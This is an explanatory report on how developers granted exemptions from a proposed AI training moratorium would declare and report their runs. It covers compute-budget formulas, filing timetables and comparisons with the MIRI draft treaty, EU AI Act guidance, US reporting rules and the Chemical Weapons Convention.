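# Declaration and reporting duties for AI training runs allowed under a moratorium exemption

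## What a moratorium exemption is and why it carries reporting duties

A moratorium on AI training is a binding halt or cap on training AI models above a stated size or capability. An exemption is permission to carry out a training run that the moratorium would otherwise forbid, for example to build a medical model or to study how AI systems fail. The company, laboratory or agency that holds the exemption (the "exempted developer") would have to submit declarations about the run to the national or international body that administers the moratorium (the "authority"). A declaration is a formal statement of facts, and the developer is liable if the statement is false.

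No moratorium with such a procedure is in force as of December 2026, but drafts exist. The most detailed on how to handle individual training runs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The MIRI draft has two versions. One is a treaty text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is a longer report from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

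### How a model is trained

An AI model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters, which start out random. During training, software splits text into tokens (fragments of a few characters each), and the model predicts the next token. The software then measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of tokens and produces a file of weights that anyone who holds it can copy.

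Developers divide training into two phases. Pre-training is the first large optimisation on broad data, and it gives the model most of its general knowledge. Post-training is all the training that follows, using example answers, human ratings, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. It has usually needed far less computation than pre-training, but it can substantially change what a model can do.

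During a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment, mainly so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a working model that anyone with the file can run or train further, so if an authority orders a run to stop, the model trained so far still exists.

Scher and colleagues stress that nobody writes the behaviour of such a system by hand and that its inner workings are effectively opaque. An inspector can test a finished model but cannot tell from the model file what its makers trained it for or how they trained it. Much of what an authority would want to know exists only in the records of the training process.

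### Why the limits count arithmetic

Each small change to the weights requires arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. The example run trains an invented medical model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 x (5 x 10^10) x 10^13 = 3 x 10^24 FLOP. On 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed, that takes about 86 days.

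The concern behind a moratorium is capability, but a regulator cannot measure a model's capability before the model exists. Before a training run starts, however, a developer can calculate from the plan how much computation it will use, and that computation leaves physical traces. Scher and colleagues base their argument on the chips, which are expensive and specialised, and which frontier training requires in the thousands. MIRI's *Summary* of the November 2025 version adds that the supply chain is narrow, since Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come only from ASML. An authority that knows where the chips are and how long they ran can calculate the maximum amount of training that could have taken place.

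A FLOP figure alone is a poor description of what an exemption permits, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example run a year later with 10^24 FLOP, and two years later with about a third of that. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at once. Algorithmic progress is the main reason MIRI wants to restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of runs. Under an exemption, a developer could stay within the permitted number of FLOP but use a better method than the authority knew about, and so produce a much stronger model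 than anyone had agreed to.

### The bands and carveouts in the MIRI draft

*Article IV* of the book version sets the thresholds. States may let anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run to the authority and get approval before it starts. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned. The November 2025 version has the same figures and calls the lower one the Monitored Threshold and the upper one the Strict Threshold. The example run would pass the lower threshold after about seven hours and the upper one on the twenty-ninth day, with two thirds of the training still to come.

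These thresholds are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 x 10^24. Both are 2025 models whose weights anyone can download, and both are over the Strict Threshold. MIRI estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. The drafters deliberately set the level low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they judge a threshold set too high to be far worse than one set too low. As a result, exemptions would not be rare. A medical developer, for example, would need one to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B.

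Both versions also ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. If a group of hospitals used 2 x 10^23 FLOP to train an existing open model further on patient records, it would need an exemption, even though the run would use only a fifth of the Strict Threshold. The cap probably exists because post-training starts from weights produced by earlier computation, so the new FLOP alone understate the resulting model's capabilities.

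MIRI calls an exemption a carveout. Under *Article IV*, the authority may grant one by a two-thirds vote of its Executive Council for "safety evaluations, self‑driving vehicles, medical technology", and other activities conducted in ways that its Director-General deems safe. A carveout can either allow runs above 10^24 FLOP or give runs in the monitored band a presumption of approval.

In the November version, the Executive Council begins with only the United States and China and acts by consensus. MIRI says that a technical body under the Council could authorise specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes, but that Council members can veto its decisions. Either government could therefore apparently block an exemption for a laboratory in the other's territory.

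A training run can have a narrow purpose without producing a narrow model. Ten trillion tokens is almost certainly more medical text than exists, so the example run would have to use mostly general material and would produce a broadly capable model with a medical emphasis. The application form would state the purpose accurately, but the authority would learn rather little from it about what the model could do.

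For monitored runs, *Article IV* has a fairly concrete list of what the authority receives:

- all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP
- supervised access to all the data
- notice of changes to the training procedure, from a set of small modifications agreed in advance
- checkpoints on request, including the final model
- any further documents it asks for

A single phrase covers exempted runs above the ban line, allowing them to go ahead "with ISIA oversight" (ISIA is the book version's name for the authority). The same article allows runs over the limit in one other case. A state that discovers such a run on its territory must halt and report it, and the run may resume only with the authority's approval. Neither provision specifies what the developer would have to disclose.

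The detailed duties of an exempted developer therefore have to be inferred, and the list for monitored runs is the natural starting point. It would be strange if a run large enough to fall under the ban required less disclosure than one a hundredth of its size. A carveout can lighten the procedure by creating a presumption of approval, but that presumption affects the authority's decision and leaves the duty to report unchanged.

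The inference leaves gaps. The monitored list doesn't include a statement of purpose, because purpose doesn't affect whether a run below the Strict Threshold is lawful. An exemption is granted only for a purpose, so an exempted developer would surely have to declare one. The draft also puts the reporting duty on states and leaves each state to bind its own companies, so a company's own liability for a false figure would have to come from national law.

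### What a declaration is for

Under a ban with no exemptions, an inspector who finds a thousand chips training a large model has found a violation. Once exemptions exist, the same training run may be lawful. The inspector can't tell from the chips, power draw or heat, because legality depends on what the authority agreed to. Someone therefore has to record the agreement in enough detail to compare it with what is happening in the building.

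An exemption "for medical technology" with no numbers attached would not limit the size of the training run. If the developer of the example run declares 50 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens and 3 x 10^24 FLOP, those figures become the exemption's limits, and a developer who continues to 6 x 10^24 FLOP has exceeded the compute limit, whatever the model is for. Older arms control treaties were similarly specific. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the ships to be scrapped, and the START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

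Inspectors can also test specific figures. They can check a claim that 1,024 chips ran for 86 days at 40% of peak speed against electricity records, whereas whether a laboratory is "doing medical research" is a matter of opinion. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors check that runs in the monitored band use only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist. A novel algorithm would count as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. To apply this check to an exempted run, inspectors need a declared method to compare it against.

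Reporting duties also make it easier to hold developers liable. A prosecutor can use the filing and the machine logs to prove that a developer signed a false figure, and does not have to persuade a court that the model was dangerous. If the limit had never been written down, a developer who exceeded it could claim to have misunderstood it.

Some supporters of a slowdown are wary of exemptions. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, suggests, among other ideas, barring companies from using their newest models for AI research. Ideally, the rule would include carveouts for testing, safety research and monitoring, but the group would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. The group worries that companies know far more about their own work than regulators do, and that most research advances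 both safety and capability.

Where the group does set computing power aside for safety research, it would have companies publish the results and most of the code, so that anyone who used the safety share for capability work would be giving that work to competitors. The MIRI draft would instead have the authority keep what it learns about a declared run confidential unless it finds a violation. That seems the better choice for a moratorium, since publishing the code of a large exempted run could spread the methods the moratorium is meant to hold back. But it also means that competitors and outside researchers cannot catch a false declaration, so the authority has to catch it through its own checks.

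### The pause proposals of 2026

The idea of a halt moved closer to ordinary politics in 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it did not ask for a pause.

The AI Futures Project answered a week later with options for the United States alone. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the group sees as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume. The government could enforce the pause by making companies spend all their computing power on serving existing models to outside customers, but this would leave no room for an exempted run. The group thinks reserving a share of computing power for safety research would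 be desirable even during a pause, but expects this to be complicated for the reason just given.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules in place. After that, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department.

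Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the closest thing to a reporting duty in accounts of the bill. After the pause, the department's rules would have to require firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page outline, the new agency would also monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life. The outline lists no exemption, but a page of headline points would be unlikely to include one.

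According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Whether a training run needs an exemption depends on where the compute threshold is set. The example run uses 3 x 10^24 FLOP, well under the bill's threshold of 10^25, so the pause would not apply to it, but under the MIRI draft it could not start without an exemption.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), a hostile but closely argued piece, points out that, apart from its size test, the bill bans any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors themselves say today's models have. Another is the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A strong biomedical model might have that ability at almost any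 size, so the ban could still apply to a developer well below 10^25 operations.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Reason, Casar called in November for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) and thought it might win some Republican votes. Whether such a law applied would depend on how a developer uses AI in its research, so declarations would have to cover that use as well as the size of the run.

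## The reporting timetable: what is filed before, during and after a run

No draft or law contains a complete timetable for an exempted run. The MIRI draft, the European and American reporting rules and the Chemical Weapons Convention each supply part of one. Together they suggest six steps: an advance declaration, an approval, a notice of start, notices of change, periodic reports and a notice of completion. The MIRI draft includes the declaration, the approval and the notices of change. The notice of start, the periodic reports and the notice of completion are inferred from the other regimes.

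### Who files with whom

The MIRI draft puts the reporting duty on states, so a company would file with its own government under national law, and the government would file with the authority before the run begins. If a ministry takes two weeks to check a declaration and pass it on, the developer has to file two weeks before the treaty deadline.

The November 2025 version, by Scher and colleagues, drops the book version's confidentiality rule. The authority would share information about declared runs with the United States and China so that both can check independently. A hospital group in Brazil that declared a run would in effect also be reporting to both governments.

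States have separate deadlines for the chips. Each state gives the authority a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and updates it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips requires 14 days' notice and the authority's approval. A developer who has to gather 1,024 chips from several sites would face this deadline before any deadline for the training run.

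### When a developer knows enough to file

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) divide a model's development into six "knowledge points". At each point, the developer can say more about the compute it will use. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, to help decide when companies should notify the Commission of very large models.

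| Knowledge point | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate number of weights, maximum compute available |
| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Model design, rough number of weights, amount of data, preliminary training plan |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A design and settings that have worked in smaller trial runs |
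| 4. Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips committed to the run |
| 5. Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute use |
| 6. Training completion | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Exact compute used |

The timings are approximate. AI companies publish little about how they plan, so the study relies partly on informal conversations with their employees.

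Erben and colleagues prefer notification at the fourth point. By then the developer has finished its trial runs and can estimate the compute with some confidence, but has not yet used most of it. An estimate given during infrastructure planning would be close to a guess, and a notice at completion would come too late to prevent anything. At the fourth point the developer can also give its shortest and longest expected durations and a list of milestones, which an authority would need to plan its visits.

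*Article 52* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, text as consolidated in July 2026) requires only that a company notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects developers to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if the total is later on course to exceed it.

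A company may attach arguments that its model poses no systemic risk, which Erben and colleagues think will be difficult before the model exists. The Commission can reject the arguments, and since August 2, 2026 it can also fine companies that ignore their duties, but the company does not have to wait for its answer before training. The two-week deadline for notifying starts when the company knows that the duty will apply. A developer who became certain only when it committed its chips, three days before the start, could notify as late as the eleventh day of training. The example run is too small for Article 52 to apply, but by that day it would have used almost 4 x 10^23 FLOP.

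Such a delay is tolerable when a notice only triggers further duties. Under a moratorium, the run may not start until the authority has agreed, so the fourth point is too late. Erben and colleagues list the short preparation time for regulators as its drawback. The authority's staff would have at most two weeks to read the training code, sample from 10 trillion tokens of data and judge whether the purpose is genuine. The book version gives the authority 30 days for runs far smaller than this one. If the developer of the example run filed at the fourth point and then waited 30 days, it would lose computing time equal to about a third of the run, unless it found other work for its chips. Those chips cost about $32 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for 16 H100s.

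Earlier filings rely on worse estimates, but this matters less for an exemption than for the EU notice. The EU rule requires a company to predict whether it will cross a threshold, while an exempted developer has to name a ceiling, which it could do one to three months ahead by asking for slightly more than it expects to need. At the fourth point, the developer would replace the ceiling with exact figures. No existing text has this two-step filing, but without the second step developers would have a strong incentive to ask for too much.

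The scaling experiments are training runs too, which complicates the timetable. A trial one three-hundredth the size of the example run reaches the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The developer would need approval for any trial above that size before it had the results needed to complete the main declaration. It could keep its trials below the threshold, or the authority could let it declare them in the original application.

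### Approval by silence or by signature

The two versions of the MIRI draft differ most on how approval happens. Under *Article IV* of the book version, the authority has 30 days to respond to a report on a monitored run, and the run is approved if the authority does not respond in that time. It can extend this period without limit by giving notice that it needs more time, although a state may appeal to the Director or the Executive Council against excessive delays. The rule therefore protects developers when the authority never replies, but gives them little protection when it keeps extending the deadline. It also means that if an understaffed office loses a report, the run could be approved by default.

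The November version has no such default. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the training site and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The article sets no deadline for any of this, so a developer would not know when to expect an answer.

These procedures apply to monitored runs. Above the Strict Threshold, a run cannot become exempt just because the authority fails to reply, since both versions require the authority to authorise the carveout. But a carveout can cover a whole class of activity, such as medical technology, and neither version specifies how to decide whether a particular run belongs to the class and may begin. Written approval seems better for runs above the Strict Threshold, because the developer is doing something otherwise illegal and ought to be able to produce a signed document. It would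 work better with a deadline, after which an unanswered request goes to the Executive Council.

Neither version requires a notice of start. One would not be needed if inspectors were on site. Under approval by silence, however, the authority knows only the earliest date the run may begin, and it needs the actual date to compare the declared 86 days with electricity and chip records.

### Changes, and what counts as a new run

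Over three months of training, chips fail and engineers sometimes have to return to an earlier checkpoint. The MIRI draft's pre-approved small modifications would cover such events, with the state reporting each one when it happens. Neither version of the draft gives examples, but reasonable ones would be replacing failed chips, restarting from a checkpoint, removing corrupted data, and adjusting the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) within a declared range. A larger model, more tokens, a new kind of data or an undeclared training method would change what the authority agreed to, and should need new approval.

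It is harder to say when a change counts as a new run. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights, and they treat post-training as a separate run. The Commission's guidelines instead treat everything a developer does to a model after large-scale pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Counting each later run separately leaves a gap, and so does counting all of a model's training as one run. Under the first rule, a developer could add ten rounds of post-training at 9 x 10^22 FLOP, each below the MIRI draft's cap of 10^23, and reach 9 x 10^23 in total, though the authority would see all ten because each is above the Monitored Threshold. The second rule could let a developer present a year of further training as the continuation of a run that the authority had already approved. An exemption could instead count all computation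 spent on the same weights towards one total, and still require a new declaration whenever the purpose, the method or the permitted total changes.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a different test for a company that modifies somebody else's model. The company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 10^24 FLOP, so another company could do as much further training as the entire Strict Threshold allows before the duties applied. That is far too loose for a moratorium. The MIRI draft's post-training cap is ten times tighter, but Scher and colleagues intend it for models created before the agreement. An exemption would therefore have to state how much post-training it includes and who may do it.

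Some developers may also move to continuous training, where they keep updating a model, so no run clearly begins or ends. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers should give notice when they commit to a training plan that will cross the threshold within a set period. An authority could avoid the problem by giving every exemption an end date.

### Periodic reports and the American rules of 2023–24

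The MIRI draft requires no regular report on an individual run. The United States came close to requiring one. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models". Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and on September 11 it proposed making the reporting regular.

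Under the proposal, companies would have filed every quarter, covering the past quarter's activity and plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria could have stopped filing only after submitting seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold over thirty times the size of the example run.

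The rule never took effect. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note on chip exports by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the order "now-repealed".

Quarterly reports would suit an exempted run badly. The example run lasts 86 days, so if it began on the first day of a quarter, it would end before the first report on actual training came due, and the authority would have seen only a plan. Reports tied to compute would work better. One report for every 10^24 FLOP would fall on days 29, 58 and 86, and the developer could attach its interim evaluation results. The long series of later "no change" reports is still worth adopting, because an exempted developer still has the chips and the weights after the run ends.

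### Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The closest working precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Schedule 1 lists the chemicals that pose the greatest danger as weapons, including sarin, VX and ricin, but states may still make small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks.

The treaty, which the OPCW (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons) administers, allows each state to hold at most one tonne of these chemicals at any time and to acquire at most one tonne in any year. Production normally takes place at a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. A state may also approve one facility that makes up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and others that each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year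 for research or medicine do not have to declare anything, much like developers below the Monitored Threshold.

For the declared facilities, states must meet these deadlines:

- 180 days before a new facility begins operating: its location, with a detailed technical description
- 180 days before any planned change to what the state declared about the facility
- 90 days before each calendar year: the chemicals, quantities and purposes it expects
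- 90 days after each calendar year: what the facility made, used, shipped and stored
- 30 days before a transfer to another country, with both states giving notice

Inspectors therefore have a forecast and a later account of the same production, and can compare both with the equipment on site. The division of labour also differs from the MIRI draft, because the state approves the facility while the OPCW receives the declarations and inspects. Before a new facility operates, the state must agree detailed inspection procedures with the OPCW. At the smaller facilities, under the verification clauses in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors check whether the figures are correct and whether the quantities are consistent with the needs of the declared purpose. A similar check on a medical model would compare 3 x 10^24 FLOP with what the medical task plausibly requires.

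Declaring the facility separately from its production would work well for AI, because six months before training a developer is still planning its infrastructure and can describe a building and its chips, but not yet the model. The annual cycle would be a poor fit. If a training run finished in March, the state would not have to report it until the end of the following March, by which time the model could have been in use for a year.

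States have also relaxed one of the deadlines. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is a Schedule 1 chemical, but laboratories use tiny amounts of it in diagnostic tests. States can now give notice as late as the time of transfer if they are sending 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. A moratorium would probably need similar adjustments once its drafters saw which harmless projects the waiting periods delayed.

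### A filing calendar for the example run

The calendar below is for the example run, starting on September 1, 2027, under a moratorium modelled on the MIRI draft. It assumes that the chips are already at a declared site and that the government forwards each filing on the day it arrives. It combines the book version's 30-day review with the November version's written approval. Neither version sets a deadline for the authority to decide on a carveout, so the June date is only a guess at how long the decision would take.

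| Date | Step | Who acts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 2027 | Application for the exemption, with purpose and compute ceiling | Developer to state, state to authority | Inferred |
| July 19 | Advance declaration: training code, access to data, FLOP estimate, proposed list of small changes | Developer to state, state to authority | Scher and colleagues and *Article IV*, for monitored runs |
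| August 18 | Review period ends | Authority | *Article IV*, for monitored runs |
| August 20 | Chips committed; final figures replace the ceiling | Developer to state, state to authority | Inferred from Erben and colleagues |
| August 31 | Written approval at the site | US and Chinese inspectors | Scher and colleagues, for monitored runs |
| September 1 | Notice of start | Developer to state, state to authority | Inferred |
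| September 29 | Progress report at 10^24 FLOP | Developer to state, state to authority | Inferred |
| October 28 | Progress report at 2 x 10^24 FLOP | Developer to state, state to authority | Inferred |
| Day of any small change | Notice of change | Developer to state, state to authority | Scher and colleagues and *Article IV*, for monitored runs |
| November 25 | Notice of completion at 3 x 10^24 FLOP | Developer to state, state to authority | Inferred |
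| December 23 | Closing report | Developer to state, state to authority | Inferred; 90 days, as for chemicals, would end on February 23, 2028 |

The timetable leaves little room for late changes of plan. Suppose the developer decides in October to train on another trillion tokens, which would take 3 x 10^23 FLOP and about nine more days. This would exceed the declared total, so it needs new approval. The review takes 30 days, so the authority has to receive the request by October 26 if training is to continue without a break after November 25. If the developer misses that date, it has to stop at 3 x 10^24 FLOP, save a checkpoint and wait.

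## Declaring the compute budget

The compute budget is the total amount of arithmetic that a developer declares for a run. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires an estimate before any monitored run, but it defines only the unit and leaves the method of calculation open. The European rules are more detailed, because companies need the same number to find out whether the AI Act's threshold applies to them. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out two methods, and companies may choose either. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the JRC, would make them report both. The guidelines are non-binding, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

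### Two ways to calculate it

One method starts from the hardware:

C = N x H x U x L

| Symbol | Meaning | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| C | Training compute, in FLOP | The result |
| N | Number of chips | 1,024 |
| H | Peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second | 9.89 x 10^14 |
| U | Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves | 0.40 |
| L | Length of the run, in seconds | 7.43 x 10^6 (86 days) |

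At peak speed the 1,024 chips would perform 1.01 x 10^18 FLOP per second, and at 40% utilisation they perform 4.05 x 10^17. Over 86 days that comes to 3.01 x 10^24 FLOP.

The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 x P x D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The formula holds for dense models, which use every weight for every token. The example run's 50 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens give 3 x 10^24 FLOP.

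The results match so closely because the example's 86 days come from dividing 3 x 10^24 by the cluster's working speed. In a real run they will match less closely, mostly because utilisation varies. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, so the same chips running for the same 86 days could perform from 1.5 x 10^24 to 4.5 x 10^24 FLOP.

The two methods may also not be independent. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by measuring how many tokens the model processes per second, using the number of weights to convert this into operations per second, and dividing by the chips' maximum. If a developer puts the resulting percentage into the hardware formula, N, H and L cancel out and leave 6 x P x D, so the authority receives the same estimate twice. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check only if utilisation is measured another way, such as with the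 chips' own counters.

In the model formula, D must count a token each time the model trains on it, or the formula will understate compute. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. A medical developer with a small set of patient records might well repeat its data as many times, and if it declared only the distinct tokens, its figure would be too low by a factor of 164.

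The formula also omits the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, the simple formula gives 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 x 10^25, a difference of about 6%. A model that trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, such as complete patient histories, would need the detailed count.

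### Number formats and partly active models

Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers (the FP16 format), but chips can typically do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers (FP8). If the example run used FP8 instead, at the same utilisation, it would finish the same number of operations in 43 days. H therefore has to be the peak speed for the format in use, and a developer who changes format during a run has to calculate each phase separately.

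The Commission and Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever the format. Scher and colleagues have the developer calculate two figures, the actual number of operations and the equivalent number in FP16, and declare the higher one. They don't give a conversion table. Their measure of chip capacity multiplies operations by bit length, however, which suggests that an 8-bit operation is worth half an FP16 operation and a 32-bit one is worth two. On that reading, the example run would come out as follows:

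| Format | Actual operations | FP16 equivalent | Declared figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 3 x 10^24 | 1.5 x 10^24 | 3 x 10^24 |
| FP16 | 3 x 10^24 | 3 x 10^24 | 3 x 10^24 |
| FP32 | 3 x 10^24 | 6 x 10^24 | 6 x 10^24 |

Developers can't reduce their declared compute by using lower-precision numbers, which seems to be the purpose of the rule. Counting 32-bit operations at a higher rate is harder to defend, since Erben and colleagues report that a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one at the same number of operations. The higher rate probably matters little, because few developers would choose a format that doubles their training time.

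The number format matters more for extreme designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with additions on 1-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues estimate that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce the example run to 8 x 10^22 FLOP and bring it below every ban in the MIRI draft. But they derive the 0.16 from energy consumption, which can fall without reducing the number of operations. The MIRI definition refers to "mathematical operations" in whatever format the developer uses, so the total would most likely stay near 3 x 10^24 FLOP.

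For mixture-of-experts models, P counts only the active weights, meaning those used for each token. In these models, a routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A model with 500 billion weights that uses 50 billion for each token has the same compute budget as the example model, although it is ten times the size.

Developers use mixture-of-experts designs because they get more capability from the same amount of computation, and this advantage may grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, an authority that judged a design by its small trial runs would underestimate the full-sized model. The budget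 should at least list total and active weights separately, even though developers tend to treat both as trade secrets.

### What goes into the total

Both formulas are easy to apply once the developer knows which computation to include. By default, Erben and colleagues include all computation that contributes directly to the final model's weights. In doubtful cases, they count computation that updates those weights or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

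The Commission's general rule is broader, as it says companies should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the Commission also lists exceptions. Scher and colleagues provide only their definition of a training run.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
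| The model's own attempts during reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Training texts that another model writes | Yes, unless public | No | No rule |
| Training of a "teacher" model | No | No | No rule |
| Discarded runs | No | No | Yes, if they update weights |
| Tests of the finished model | No | No | No |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts changes no weights, but the compute it uses counts under the JRC study's second test because the attempts depend on the model's current state. Leaving it out can greatly understate the total. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 x 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A developer who counted only the learning would have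 declared about 0.2% of the total.

A much smaller omission can bring a run under a limit. Suppose a hospital group takes the finished example model and trains it further on diagnostic problems. The model generates 500 billion tokens of attempts at 2 FLOP per weight per token, which takes 5 x 10^22 FLOP. The group then trains on the best 200 billion tokens at 6 FLOP per weight per token, which takes 6 x 10^22 FLOP. The total of 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP is just over the MIRI draft's cap on post-training, so the group needs an exemption. If it leaves out the attempts, it declares 6 x 10^22 FLOP and needs only the ordinary approval for a monitored run.

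The European texts differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by an AI model. Suppose 2 trillion of the example run's tokens come from another model with 100 billion active weights, and the developer keeps one text in five. The other model must then write 10 trillion tokens, which takes 2 x 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts all of this compute, including for the rejected texts, which raises the total to 5 x 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues count none of it, because other developers could reuse the texts, so the total stays at 3 x 10^24 FLOP. The Commission also exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The developer could therefore take 2 x 10^24 FLOP off its total by putting the data set online, without changing the model.

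Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which can transfer much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the original compute. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run the teacher when its outputs serve as training signals, but not the compute used to train it. Including all of the teacher's training compute would put nearly every student over any limit, however little it had learned. For an exemption, it would be more useful for developers to list synthetic data and teachers on separate lines, with each model's name and the number of tokens it produced. The authority could then see what help the model had received without converting it into FLOP.

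Discarded runs are where a moratorium most clearly needs stricter rules than the EU's. The Commission does not count experiments that only teach the engineers something, and Erben and colleagues do not count abandoned branches of a run. These exclusions are reasonable for a law about models that companies put on the market, but under a moratorium an abandoned branch is itself a concern, because somebody could keep its last checkpoint. The MIRI definition does count large searches for the best training settings if they update weights.

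Restarts have a similar but smaller effect. The example run performs 3.5 x 10^22 FLOP a day. If its engineers twice return to a checkpoint from three days earlier, the chips do 2.1 x 10^23 FLOP of work that doesn't go into the final model. The hardware formula then gives 3.2 x 10^24 FLOP, while the model formula still gives 3 x 10^24. Ordinary faults waste far less compute. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but these failures reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

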